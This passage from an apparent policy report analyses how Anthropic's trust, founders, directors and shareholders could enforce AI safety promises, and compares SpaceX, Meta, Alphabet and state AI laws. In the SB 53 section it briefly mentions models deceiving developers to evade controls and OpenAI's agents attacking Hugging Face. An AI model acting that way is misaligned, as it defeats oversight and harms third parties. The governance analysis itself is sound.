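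At OpenAI in 2023, employees had no formal vote on Altman's dismissal and had to threaten to leave. Anthropic's employees have a formal role in a dispute with the trust, and they could still threaten to leave. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* quotes the company's then general counsel, Brian Israel, as telling worried investors and clients that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic. He was right that the legal structure is different, but a charter cannot prevent employees from leaving.

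Anthropic has also planned for somebody else obtaining the Class T stock. Directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose, according to a Reuters report on the filing carried by the Utah broadcaster KSL. This safeguard is fairly weak because the provisions leave directors a lot of freedom to balance profit against the public interest.

### When founders leave

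The founders' control can become more concentrated before it ends. With seven founders, four must agree on how to vote the Class F share. If two leave, three of the remaining five can decide, so the Amodeis would need only one other founder to agree.

Once most of the founders have gone, the Class F share disappears and the Class E shares expire with it, so employees lose their part in overruling the trust. The trust would then have the strongest position of any single stockholder, and thezvi expects it to run Anthropic from then on.

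Directors would also serve three-year terms in three groups of similar size, so the seven seats would probably split two, two and three. An investor who bought most of the Class A shares might then need several annual meetings to replace the directors ordinary stockholders elect, and would still have only three of the seven seats.

This is a sensible plan for a company that expects to outlive its founders, but the timing is poor for safety. The founders are in their thirties and forties and could stay for decades, while Anthropic expects AI to become extremely powerful much sooner. The trust would be strongest only after others had made many of the most important launch decisions.

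### Power over a model's release

Neither the trust nor the board has a general right to approve Anthropic's launches, apart from the exception for cases that rely heavily on risks other developers already create. The trust can demand outside reviews and advises Anthropic's leaders on major decisions about AI risks and effects on society, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*.

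In other cases, the trust has to work through the directors. If a safety team wanted more time before a launch and the chief executive refused, the trustees would have until the launch date to hear about the dispute and persuade four directors to stop the launch. If their own appointees refused, the trustees could replace the three whose seats they fill freely, but they would still need a fourth vote.

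Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told La Nación that the trust can't make everyday decisions for directors or managers and may be unable to remove a majority of the board. The threat of removal can still influence directors, but it is better suited to a long disagreement about the company's direction than to a dispute over an imminent launch.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the more useful power because it can halt a release directly. Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee, and the trust appointed both its members, Narasimhan and Liddell. That committee has only the authority that the board or the company's rules give it, so an outsider should check whether its charter lets it stop a launch, see unredacted test results and hire its own experts, or only make recommendations to the other five directors.

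Anthropic credits Narasimhan with overseeing the development and approval of more than 35 medicines, so he knows an industry in which firms must finish testing a product before they can sell it. He also runs a very large company, which limits the time he can spend on Anthropic.

### How independent the trustees are

The ban on owning Anthropic shares is the strongest evidence that the trustees are independent, but it can't show that they have the information or determination to oppose the company.

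Trustees are paid $400,000 a year, which could matter to one with little other wealth, as Robyn Denholm's earnings as a director did in the Tesla case. Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, is unlikely to need the money.

Whoever can end a trustee's appointment can threaten the trustee's pay. Under the 2023 design, trustees served one-year terms and elected their own successors. If those rules still apply, Amodei can't remove a trustee who annoys him, but the other trustees can decline to re-elect one who always votes in the minority.

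The trust's budget is another possible source of pressure. Class T stock earns nothing, so the trust depends on Anthropic for money. Paying five trustees costs about $2 million a year, which is trivial for the company. The cost of lawyers and technical experts matters more, because the trustees may need them most when they disagree with management. A budget that Anthropic promised several years ahead would protect the trustees better than one it approved each year.

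Anthropic's founders helped choose the first trustees, which suggests that the trust began with people who broadly shared the founders' views. Their role in that choice is weaker evidence about the trust today, because its membership has changed. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, is one of the original five, but Bernanke, the national security expert Richard Fontaine and the physicist Christopher Stubbs joined later, so at least three of the first five have left. Anthropic also announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a legal scholar who helped lead California's working group on advanced AI models.

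The five trustees are distinguished, and most built their careers and reputations independently of Anthropic. But none is mainly known for technical research on AI safety, as Christiano was. The trust looks to thezvi like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Its members can recognise a badly run decision, but they may struggle to tell whether a doubtful test result is a minor flaw or a serious warning. They would have to rely on Anthropic's staff or outside reviewers to judge that.

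Charitable giving creates a less obvious conflict, which the ban on owning shares doesn't address. Shah comes from global health, a field that could receive large sums from the founders' pledges and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund. The court's reasoning about university donors in the Oracle case applies if a trustee's employer receives, or hopes to receive, money from Anthropic's founders.

### How independent the directors are

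Unlike the trustees, the outside directors they appoint receive about three quarters of their pay in stock. At the offer price, one year's award of $325,000 is about 3,900 shares. A director who kept four such awards would lose about $13,000 if the price fell by 1%.

That is too little to decide the vote of someone like Hastings, who made his fortune at Netflix. Narasimhan, who sits on the safety and risk committee, had a listed holding worth about $14.6 million at the offer price, far more than Hastings's own shares. A delay that reduced Anthropic's value by $10 billion would cost him nearly $100,000. That is still a modest sum for the head of Novartis, but a firm could easily choose safety committee members who own no stock.

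Liddell is also a director of Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which, like Helion, is developing fusion power. A board seat is a much smaller interest than Altman's stake in Helion, but an outsider should still ask whether Liddell owns shares in Commonwealth and whether the company hopes to sell power to Anthropic or its suppliers.

The trust's choice of directors also suggests that the trustees want a competent board for a very large company. When the trust appointed Hastings, Shah praised his leadership experience, his philanthropy and his commitment to addressing AI's challenges for society (Anthropic). Kreps co-founded the data software company Confluent, and Liddell had been a senior executive as well as a government official. Experienced executives are used to challenging a chief executive, but they may also be more sympathetic than a safety researcher to the commercial cost of a delay.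 The appointments can't show how any of the four would vote on a dangerous model.

Daniela Amodei's seat on the nominating committee is the clearest weakness in the formal structure, because she helps decide whether the trust's fourth nominee can join the board that supervises her and her brother. She could advise the committee without having a vote if, as the company might argue, she knows which candidates could work well with the other directors.

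### The case for keeping investors out

Anthropic argues that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" (The Straits Times). The founders' votes and the trust's board seats make it very difficult for ordinary shareholders to sell the company to the highest bidder or elect directors who put growth first.

Gadinis illustrates the danger with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk was the wrong person to run the platform, refusing his offer could have breached their duties to shareholders because the price was so high. Anthropic's board, by contrast, could legally refuse a buyer who wanted the company's models for a harmful purpose, and the founders can outvote every other stockholder.

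The structure also spreads power more widely than those of other founder-controlled firms. Mark Zuckerberg can choose Meta's whole board by himself. Dario Amodei needs three other founders to agree before he can direct the Class F share, and even all seven founders together can't freely fill a majority of the board seats. If the other founders became convinced that Amodei was acting recklessly, they could vote against him.

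But seven founders who think alike provide less of a check than seven independent people would, and these seven have worked closely together since before they left OpenAI and have similar amounts of money at stake. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, warned La Nación about "echo chambers" in Silicon Valley, where people sincerely believe their work is good for humanity and may not ask the right questions about it.

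Shareholders sometimes push for more caution. The Straits Times points out that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, after resisting shareholder activists who had raised the issue for years. Protecting Anthropic's leaders from investors would also protect them from investors who want the company to be more careful.

Most of the pressure in a launch decision comes from customers, rivals and the bill for computing power. Anthropic will probably have to raise more money to meet that bill, and investors who have no say over the board can still refuse to buy its shares. Each founder also has around $20 billion that depends on the share price. The structure protects Anthropic's mission well against a hostile buyer, but it does much less to stop the people who already run the company from rejecting a three-week launch delay.

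### Whether the trust has ever opposed management

Critics often object that the trust has never visibly opposed Anthropic's managers, and the limited public record supports this. The trust has appointed directors, and Anthropic met its 2023 promise that trust-elected directors would form a majority within four years. But there is no known case in which the trustees removed a director, blocked a launch or publicly criticised the company.

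The trustees had at least one obvious opportunity to influence a decision in February 2026, when the board had to consult them before Anthropic dropped its main safety pledge. Outsiders saw only the new policy, so they can't tell whether the trustees supported the change, objected in private and lost, or asked for concessions.

A lack of public disputes is only weak evidence that the trust is ineffective, because an effective trust would settle most disagreements in private. Suppose, hypothetically, that a serious dispute arises in one year out of four, and that an effective trust makes one dispute in five public. The chance of a public dispute in any year is then 5%. Over three years, the chance of no public dispute is 86% with an effective trust, compared with 100% with a trust that never opposes management.

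An observer who began with even odds that the trust was effective should therefore lower that estimate to about 46% after three quiet years, and would lower it to 37% after ten. Three quiet years are weak evidence that the trust is powerless, and they give no reason to rely on it.

Anthropic could provide much better evidence, with little downside, by reporting each year how often the trustees asked for an outside review, how often they advised against a decision, and whether management followed their advice. It could withhold the details until a model was no longer commercially sensitive. OpenAI's committee has at least two formal delays on record.

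## What shareholders can enforce, and what founder control takes away

If a board won't hold its chief executive to a safety promise, shareholders may try. Unlike the public, they receive regular disclosures, vote on directors and pay, and can put proposals to other shareholders, sue, or sell their shares. When a founder holds most of the votes, other shareholders can force the firm to act against the founder's wishes only by suing, and SpaceX has restricted shareholder lawsuits.

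### What a firm has to disclose

A prospectus must describe the main risks to the business. Once listed, a firm must publish annual and quarterly reports and promptly disclose certain major events. Investors can sue over false statements in these documents, which gives lawyers a reason to check them closely. Anthropic stated in an amended prospectus that it had crossed its automated-research threshold.

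General warnings are less useful. Head Topics' *Anthropic raises $81.3 billion in record IPO* reports that the filing warns of catastrophic or existential risks from advanced AI. Such a warning informs investors, but it also helps the firm defend itself if they sue after a disaster.

A Delaware public benefit corporation must also report to shareholders at least every two years on how well it has served its public purpose. The board usually chooses the standards and judges whether the company has met them. An investor can still compare one report with the next and ask why a standard has disappeared.

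### Votes on directors and pay

Shareholders normally elect directors and hold an advisory vote on executive pay at least every three years. At SpaceX, Meta and Alphabet, the founders have enough votes to decide every election. Elon Musk held 85.1% of SpaceX's votes before its June 2026 listing, according to CTV News. The listing will have reduced that only slightly, because the new shares are about 5% of the company and carry one vote each. Mark Zuckerberg has 60.6% of Meta's votes (Rijo, 2026, *Meta's forecasts show it must raise hundreds of billions*). Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have 52.7% of Alphabet's, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the company's filings.

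| Firm | Founders' votes | Most that all other shareholders could muster |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | 85.1% | 14.9% |
| Meta | 60.6% | 39.4% |
| Alphabet | 52.7% | 47.3% |

A losing vote can still show what outside investors think, once the insiders' votes are removed. Alphabet's Class B shares carry ten votes each and belong almost entirely to insiders. They had 8,358 million votes at the June 2026 meeting, where shareholders cast 12,370 million votes on most items. If every Class B holder voted with the board, outsiders cast the remaining 4,013 million.

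The official result on executive pay was 80.75% in favour, or 9,989 million votes. Subtracting the Class B votes leaves about 1,631 million votes in favour from outsiders, or 41% of their total. Most outside votes opposed the pay plan, and shareholders won't vote on it again until 2029.

Meta's *Schedule 14C* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg's holding companies, with 56.1% of the votes, approved a new class of non-voting shares on 20 October by written consent, without a shareholder meeting. Every shareholder will receive one of these Class C shares for each share they own. Hoffman (2026) points out in *Meta’s new class of nonvoting stock lets Zuckerberg fund AI* that Meta can then sell more Class C shares to pay for AI without reducing Zuckerberg's voting power. Investors lose some leverage, because a founder who needs a lot of money would otherwise have to accept a smaller share of the votes.

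The plan also lets Zuckerberg reduce his financial stake. According to Meta's *Form 8-K* (2026), he can freely sell 20% of his Class C shares. If he sells the others, he must generally give up votes too, but this restriction lifts on another 2.5% of the original number each quarter while he works full-time in Meta's leadership. Lifting it on the remaining 80% would take eight years. By about 2035 he could sell half his present financial interest in Meta and keep all his votes.

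Union pension funds have sued in Delaware to stop the plan (Law360's *Meta Investors Say No-Vote Stock Plan Benefits Zuckerberg*). Meta, then called Facebook, proposed something similar in 2016 and dropped it the next year, shortly before Zuckerberg was due to testify in a shareholder suit. A committee of directors whom Meta calls independent unanimously supports the new plan, and such a committee's approval has given more protection in court since Delaware changed its law in 2025. The outcome will help to show how much power shareholders have lost.

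### Proposals about AI

US rules generally let someone who has held $2,000 of a company's stock for three years put a proposal on the ballot. Most proposals are advisory, so the board can ignore them even if they pass. They mainly bring publicity and force the board to explain its position.

Alphabet's board opposed all ten shareholder proposals in 2026, and all ten failed. The table divides the votes in favour by 4,013 million, as for the pay vote.

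| Proposal | Votes for | Official support | Estimated outside support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on oversight of data used to train AI | 1,511 million | 12.2% | 38% |
| Report on risks from AI-generated misinformation | 1,146 million | 9.3% | 29% |
| Put AI oversight in the audit committee's charter | 461 million | 3.7% | 11% |
| Report on water use in AI development | 185 million | 1.5% | 5% |
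| Give every share one vote | 3,847 million | 31.1% | 96% |

The estimates are probably slightly high. If some Class B holders didn't vote, or supported a proposal, outsiders gave it less support than the table suggests.

The proposal for equal voting rights failed because of founder control, although outside shareholders supported it almost unanimously. The AI proposals would have failed even without founder control. This is some evidence against the idea that ordinary shareholders would insist on more caution if the founders let them, but it is weak evidence about how they would respond to a dangerous launch, because none of these AI proposals was a request for Alphabet to delay a model.

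Investors sometimes get a concession before a vote. Alphabet created a Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025, and its board cited it as a reason to reject the proposal on AI oversight. The committee met once that year. Large investors can also press companies publicly. *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight* (Nolan, 2026) describes a coalition managing $1.15 trillion that asked Alphabet how it monitors governments' use of its AI and cloud services.

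One proposal at Meta's May 2026 meeting was for the board to study linking executive pay to improvements in child safety. Proxy Impact's *Shareholders Move to Link Meta Executive Pay to Child Safety* (2026) contrasts this with a new bonus plan that pays in full only if Meta's market value reaches $9 trillion by 2031. Proxy Impact filed the proposal, so it is not neutral, but its point about the size of the target is fair. The proposal could not have passed without Zuckerberg's support.

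SpaceX shareholders may not get even an advisory vote. Manesh (2026) says in *More Cos. Will Copy SpaceX's Shareholder Proposal Opt-Out* that the company's bylaws opt out of shareholder proposals, and expects other firms to follow. The SEC is also preparing to leave the rules on proposals to the states, and Law360's *Investors Wary Of State Shareholder Proposal Retrenchment* reports that investor advocates fear a "race to the bottom".

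### Suing over a misleading safety statement

Investors have two main federal claims, which require them to prove different things. Section 11 of the Securities Act covers false statements in the documents used to sell new shares. An investor doesn't have to show that the company meant to mislead, but damages are measured from the price paid, up to the offer price. If Anthropic's offer price was $83 and its shares fell to $70, someone who bought at $111.50 could recover no more than $13 a share. While the shares trade above $83, there are normally no damages.

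The other claim, under the SEC's Rule 10b-5, covers later statements too. The investor must show that the company knowingly or recklessly misled investors about something important, and that the truth caused a loss when it came out.

Whether shareholders can enforce a promise depends heavily on its wording. On the day Anthropic listed, Dario Amodei said the company would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe, and "will not bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). If Anthropic later rushed a launch, an investor would have to show that Amodei didn't mean this when he said it, and a court might call the statement too vague to rely on. A claim that Anthropic had completed a particular test would be much easier to check.

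These suits also depend on investors losing money. If breaking a safety promise raises profits and nothing goes wrong, shareholders have no loss to recover. Even when they win, the company or its insurers usually pay, so the personal penalty F in the report's inequality stays small.

Shareholders can also sue the directors on the company's behalf, which is called a derivative suit. Delaware law requires directors to make a good-faith effort to oversee the risks most central to the business. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, a Delaware judge in 2021 let shareholders pursue a claim that the board had failed to monitor aircraft safety. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid, and Boeing agreed to add a director with safety experience. Such claims rarely get that far, and this one came after the deaths.

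Shareholders can bring these suits in Delaware even when a founder holds a majority of the votes. Meta's shareholders sued Zuckerberg and other directors over the company's breach of a privacy agreement with federal regulators, and the defendants settled for $190 million in 2025.

### How SpaceX limits lawsuits

SpaceX moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas, where a company can bar derivative suits by shareholders who together own less than 3% of its stock. At SpaceX's listing value of $1.77 trillion, 3% was worth about $53 billion. Richard Tornetta, whose suit over Musk's Tesla pay went to Delaware's highest court, owned nine Tesla shares, far below a 3% threshold.

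SpaceX's bylaws also limit suits over false statements. National Law Review's *SpaceX’s Novel Shareholder Dispute-Resolution Bylaws Could Have Far-Reaching Implications* explains that Section 11 claims go to the Texas Business Court, while Rule 10b-5 claims would ultimately go to private arbitration in Houston. Shareholders must bring their claims individually in both places. If 10,000 investors each lost $2,000, a class action for $20 million could attract good lawyers, but few people would hire a lawyer to recover $2,000.

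In September 2025, the SEC stopped treating mandatory arbitration as an obstacle to a listing. Mondaq's *SpaceX Becomes The First Major IPO Issuer* calls SpaceX the first major company to use the new policy. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily* expect court challenges and warn that SpaceX could face an impractical number of separate arbitrations. Investors shouldn't assume that the rules will survive or that a court will strike them down in time to help.

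Bruce Herbert, an investment manager who has challenged Musk at Tesla, says the SpaceX rules close "the voting door, the courthouse door and the proposal door" all at once (The Standard's *SpaceX IPO gives Musk sweeping power and curbs shareholder rights*). A possible merger with Tesla could soon test those rules. Musk runs both companies, and each has formed a special committee of directors to consider its options (Law360's *SpaceX, Tesla Special Committees Review Potential Merger*).

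### Musk's award for reaching Mars

SpaceX's board has granted Musk a billion restricted shares on top of the roughly five billion he owned (Roytburg (2026)). They vest in 15 parts of about 67 million shares each as the company reaches higher market values (Fortune (2026)). Musk gets the full award only if SpaceX is worth $7.5 trillion and a million people live on Mars.

The new shares in Musk's award might be worth $600 billion if SpaceX reached $7.5 trillion, but the award depends on a city on Mars. His existing shares were worth about $700 billion at the expected listing value, so a 1% fall in SpaceX's price would immediately cost him around $7 billion. That loss would matter far more than the award in a decision about a three-week delay at xAI, SpaceX's AI business.

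Another part of his pay deserves more attention from people worried about AI, because it would reward him if SpaceX put large data centres in space, expanding the computing power available to AI developers. Rallies' *SpaceX Grants Musk 1.3B Super-Voting Shares in $175B Compensation for $75B IPO* claims that he can already vote the restricted shares in both awards. An investor should check this in the company's filings. If it is right, the awards have increased his control even if he never meets the targets.

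### Enforcing a public benefit corporation's duty

Shareholders of a Delaware public benefit corporation can also sue directors for neglecting their duty to balance profit against other interests. The shareholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the stock. If the company is listed, $2 million of stock is enough when that is less than 2%.

This makes Anthropic much easier to sue than OpenAI. At the offer price, $2 million buys about 24,100 Anthropic shares. Two per cent of OpenAI, at its $852 billion valuation, is worth about $17 billion. Musk, Zuckerberg and Alphabet's founders don't face such suits because their companies aren't public benefit corporations.

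Meeting the threshold is easier than winning, because the law protects directors if their decision was informed and disinterested and a person of sound judgment could have approved it. Anthropic's directors could probably defend either a cautious launch or a fast one under that test. Courts have hardly tested the duty, and a charter can limit directors' personal liability, so the most realistic remedy is an order to reconsider a decision.

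Only shareholders can bring this claim, and they could also use it to push for less caution. An investor who thought Anthropic had sacrificed too much profit could argue under the same law that the board had neglected shareholders.

### What research says about unequal voting rights

*Extreme Governance* (Gompers, Ishii and Metrick, 2010) studied US companies with more than one class of share. Companies tended to be worth more when insiders had a larger claim to the profits, and less when insiders had more of the votes. *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies* (Masulis, Wang and Xie, 2009) found that when the gap between insiders' voting power and their financial stake was wider, chief executives received higher pay and made acquisitions that were worse for shareholders.

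The effect of unequal voting rights on a company's value seems to change as the company ages. *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, 2018) found that companies with unequal voting rights were worth more around the time they listed than similar companies with a single class of share, but that this advantage faded over roughly six to nine years, perhaps because a founder's judgment is most valuable while the business is new. Robert Jackson, then an SEC commissioner, reported in 2018 that seven or more years after listing, companies whose unequal voting rights never expired were worth less than companies whose rights had an end date.

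These averages come from companies that chose their own voting structures, so we can't tell from them whether the structure caused the difference. Meta and Alphabet are well past the nine-year mark and have made their shareholders very rich. The studies measure value to shareholders, which a company can increase by taking risks with other people's safety.

The best argument for founder control comes from the law professors Zohar Goshen and Assaf Hamdani, in *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* (2016). A founder may understand a plan that investors can't properly assess. If investors could dismiss the founder whenever they had doubts, they might end a good plan too early. This argument applies well to safety delays, because a founder may have good reason to worry about a strange test result but be unable to prove to investors that it matters.

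### A cautious founder and a reckless one

Control removes two kinds of pressure from shareholders. They can't punish the founder for breaking a promise, and they can't punish the founder for keeping one that costs them money. If d is the expected personal cost of angering shareholders with a delay, the condition for keeping the promise becomes

s × ΔV + d ≤ q × F + r + m

Suppose a hired chief executive would lose $40 million if dismissed, and the chance that shareholders dismiss them is 10% if they accept a costly delay but only 2% if they break the safety promise. Then d is $4 million (10% of $40 million), and the shareholders' part of q × F is $0.8 million (2% of $40 million). If the executive had majority control, both amounts would disappear, and delaying would cost them $3.2 million less relative to breaking the promise.

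So founder control can make a safety promise more credible when shareholders care mostly about profit. But if the founder doesn't care about the promise, m is close to zero, and no shareholder can make up for that indifference. Founder control makes the outcome depend heavily on one person's character, which can change and is hard for outsiders to observe.

Musk has more control of SpaceX than he said he wanted at Tesla. In 2025 he said he wanted enough control of Tesla to steer it well, but not so much that nobody could remove him "if I go crazy" (Mint's *How SpaceX’s IPO cements Elon Musk’s grip on the company*).

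Zuckerberg's share sales could also make him either more or less cautious. As his stake shrinks, a delay will cost him less, which should make caution easier. But he will also lose less if Meta damages itself, and the other shareholders still won't be able to replace him.

### Investors that also do business with the firm

Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Nvidia have invested in AI developers that also buy computing power or chips from them or their customers. These investors can gain from faster growth through both the value of their shares and sales.

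Anthropic has agreed to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud services. At Google Cloud's 2025 operating margin of 23.7%, the contract would earn Google about $26 billion in operating profit. If a long halt to development led Anthropic to cancel a tenth of the contract, Google would lose about $2.6 billion of that profit, on top of any fall in the value of its Anthropic shares. A three-week delay would cost Google very little, because Anthropic would still owe the money.

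Nvidia was due to buy $10 billion of Anthropic stock alongside the public offering, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut*. A 1% fall in Anthropic's share price would reduce the value of that stake by $100 million. Losing a $1 billion chip order would cost Nvidia $700 million in profit, at an illustrative margin of 70%. Nvidia therefore has a stronger reason to want Anthropic to keep buying computing power than to protect its investment.

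Google, Amazon and Microsoft have little formal power over safety at the AI firms they invest in. Google and Amazon's Class N shares in Anthropic carry no general votes, and Microsoft can't elect OpenAI's directors. Their influence comes from contracts, new funding and control of scarce computing power. Google also builds competing models, so it could gain customers from a delay at Anthropic.

A supplier could use that influence to enforce a safety promise, for example through a contract that lets it suspend service after a serious breach. Investors can look for such a term in the contracts attached to a prospectus. But a supplier that suspended service would lose revenue.

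### Selling the shares

An investor who can't change a company can always sell their shares, but someone else has to buy them. Investors ordered nearly seven times the shares available in Anthropic's offering, so one worried investor's refusal to buy would have made little difference.

*The Impact of Impact Investing* (Berk and van Binsbergen, 2021) estimates that investors who avoid companies for ethical reasons raise those companies' cost of capital too little to affect the companies' decisions. *Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) argues on theoretical grounds that voting works better than selling if most investors care at least a little about social harm. Shareholders of founder-controlled firms can't win a vote, and they gain little influence by selling. Refusing to buy newly issued shares puts more pressure on a company, especially one that needs large sums for computing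 power, but it also requires many investors to act together.

### What Anthropic's share price can tell an outsider

Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above the expected range of $70 to $78. They opened at $111.50 on 19 November, reached $115 and closed at $97.17. Neither the high price nor the fall during the day is evidence of whether investors trusted the company's safety promises.

Suppose Anthropic would be worth K if it kept a costly promise and B if it broke it. If investors see a chance p that it will keep the promise, they should value it at

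p × K + (1 − p) × B

To work out from Anthropic's valuation how likely it is to keep its promise, an outsider also needs to know what the company would be worth if it kept the promise and what it would be worth if it broke it. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, guesses of $1.4 trillion if it keeps the promise and $1.6 trillion if it breaks it imply a 50% chance that it keeps it. Raising both guesses by $100 billion raises the implied chance to 100%, and lowering both by $100 billion reduces it to zero.

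Nobody could estimate K and B that precisely. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that investors' estimates of Anthropic's value fell from as much as $2 trillion in early October to between $1.2 trillion and $1.3 trillion after a sharp drop in technology shares on 5 November. A fall that large would hide the effect of any change in one promise's credibility. A better test would measure how the share price changes just after an unexpected safety decision, on a day with little other news. Even then, a fall would show only that investors expected the decision to cost money.

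The share price is even less informative about harm to people outside the company, because investors subtract only what they expect Anthropic to lose or pay. If a launch has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, the same odds as in the earlier example, the expected harm is $10 billion. If investors think courts would make Anthropic pay 5% of the damage, this risk lowers the company's expected value by $500 million, or about three cents on an $83 share.

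Large index funds might care about more of the damage because they own shares in almost every company. If an AI accident cost other listed firms $400 billion, a fund with 1% of each would lose $4 billion. James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, similarly argued in a Delaware court that Meta's directors should consider the harm its products do to shareholders' other investments. The court dismissed his case in 2024 and held that directors owe their duty to investors as owners of that particular company.

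Harm to outsiders affects the share price more when victims can make the company pay. A coalition of advocacy groups is suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that the companies knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm (Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). If claims like this began to succeed, even investors who cared only about their returns would have a reason to ask about safety.

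## What regulators can require and verify

Most shareholder suits over a broken safety promise depend on investors having lost money, but regulators can act earlier. Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. Such laws turn part of a voluntary promise into a legal duty, although the firm still decides what to promise.

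### State laws that bind a firm to its own framework

California's SB 53 (reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, 2025) puts its main duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had over $500 million in revenue the previous year. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, comply with it and review it every year. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about those risks or about a firm's compliance, but exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time.

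SB 53 specifies the topics a firm's framework must cover but doesn't set standards for them. For example, a firm must describe how it sets its danger thresholds, but it could promise very little and still comply. Vague promises are also harder to break, so a firm's lawyers now have a reason to weaken the next version. After a material change, the firm has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. It can therefore loosen a rule before explaining why, though having to give a public reason discourages changes a little.

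OpenAI covers its legal duties in a document separate from its Preparedness Framework. If it broke a promise made only in that framework, it might not breach the duty to comply, unless it had also misled people about how it manages catastrophic risk.

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage, in one incident of certain kinds. Nearly all the incidents a firm must report involve injury, death or damage on that scale. The exception is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they attacked Hugging Face, so OpenAI probably had to report the attack only if it fell under this exception.

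New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law. The governor signed the final amendments in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, creates an office to administer the law. The office is part of the state's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. Illinois passed SB 315 in July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois is the only one of the three states to require an independent audit.

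The table compares these laws with the other rules in this section.

| Instrument | What the firm must do | Who checks | Maximum penalty | Conflicts or pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force | Publish and follow a framework; report serious incidents within 15 days | State emergency office; attorney general | $1 million per violation | Staff warnings must reach directors; nothing on pay |
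| California SB 813 and AB 1405, rules due by 2028 and 2029 | Nothing; the duties fall on auditors | State Government Operations Agency | An auditor can lose its official status | Auditors' conflicts only |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Much the same as SB 53; report incidents within 72 hours | New state office; attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million | Names of large owners |
| Illinois SB 315, mainly from 2028 | Much the same as New York, plus a yearly audit | Outside auditor; state emergency agency; attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million | Names of large owners; auditors' conflicts |
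| EU AI Act and code of practice | Assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents | European Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The code mentions staff incentives |
| White House accord, voluntary | Have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | The outside auditor | None | A board committee, but no known rule on pay |
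| Federal Trade Commission Act | Avoid deceiving customers | Federal Trade Commission | Usually an order first, then fines for breaking it | Only if the firm misleads customers about them |

The ownership disclosure rules in New York and Illinois reveal little about conflicts. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a private developer must name everyone who owns 5% or more, but a listed developer only has to name holders of 50% or more. Illinois uses the same thresholds. Greg Brockman's $30 billion stake is about 3.5% of OpenAI at its $852 billion valuation, so OpenAI would not have to name him. Anthropic is now listed and might have nobody to name, unless the founders' 50.1% of the votes counts as a 50% interest. A stock market prospectus is far more useful for identifying conflicts.

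### Who chooses and pays the auditor

From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires an outside auditor to report each year on whether a developer has substantially complied with its duties, including following its own framework. The auditor does not have to judge whether the framework is good enough, but must assess whether the firm has given the senior people responsible for safety enough power to do the job. Outsiders could learn from this assessment whether a safety chief can actually delay a launch.

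Auditors can see unredacted documents, but the public and the state's attorney general receive only a redacted report. The developer can make auditors work on its premises and limit their note-taking. Security is a good reason for these limits, but they make it hard for a second expert to check the auditor's work. A firm that skips its first audit risks a fine of at most $1 million, which could be less than a thorough audit costs.

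The firm also chooses and pays its auditor. Illinois bars the firm and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the audit's results. That rules out a bonus for a clean report, but an auditor may still fear losing next year's contract. Suppose an auditor earns $3 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the work for five years. If a critical report raises the chance of losing all of that work by 30 percentage points, it costs the auditor $4.5 million in expected fees.

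California has concentrated on the auditors. CIO Dive reported that Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on the same day in September 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) explains that, under the first bill, the state will designate expert bodies called independent verification organisations. These bodies may charge market rates to the firms they assess, but no firm has to hire one. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls this a "first-in-the-nation framework", although Illinois had already made audits compulsory.

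A firm may still want such an audit, because a court can treat it as relevant but not conclusive evidence when someone claims that the firm's AI caused harm. That might also encourage firms to look for lenient auditors.

California's AB 1405 requires anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law to register from 2029 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Auditors can't review their own work or negotiate for a job with the developer during the audit. They can take a job there as soon as the audit ends, though an earlier draft would have made them wait 12 months. The state can remove auditors who break the rules from the register. California will therefore vet auditors more strictly than Illinois but, unlike Illinois, won't require developers to hire them.

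### An audit experiment in Gujarat

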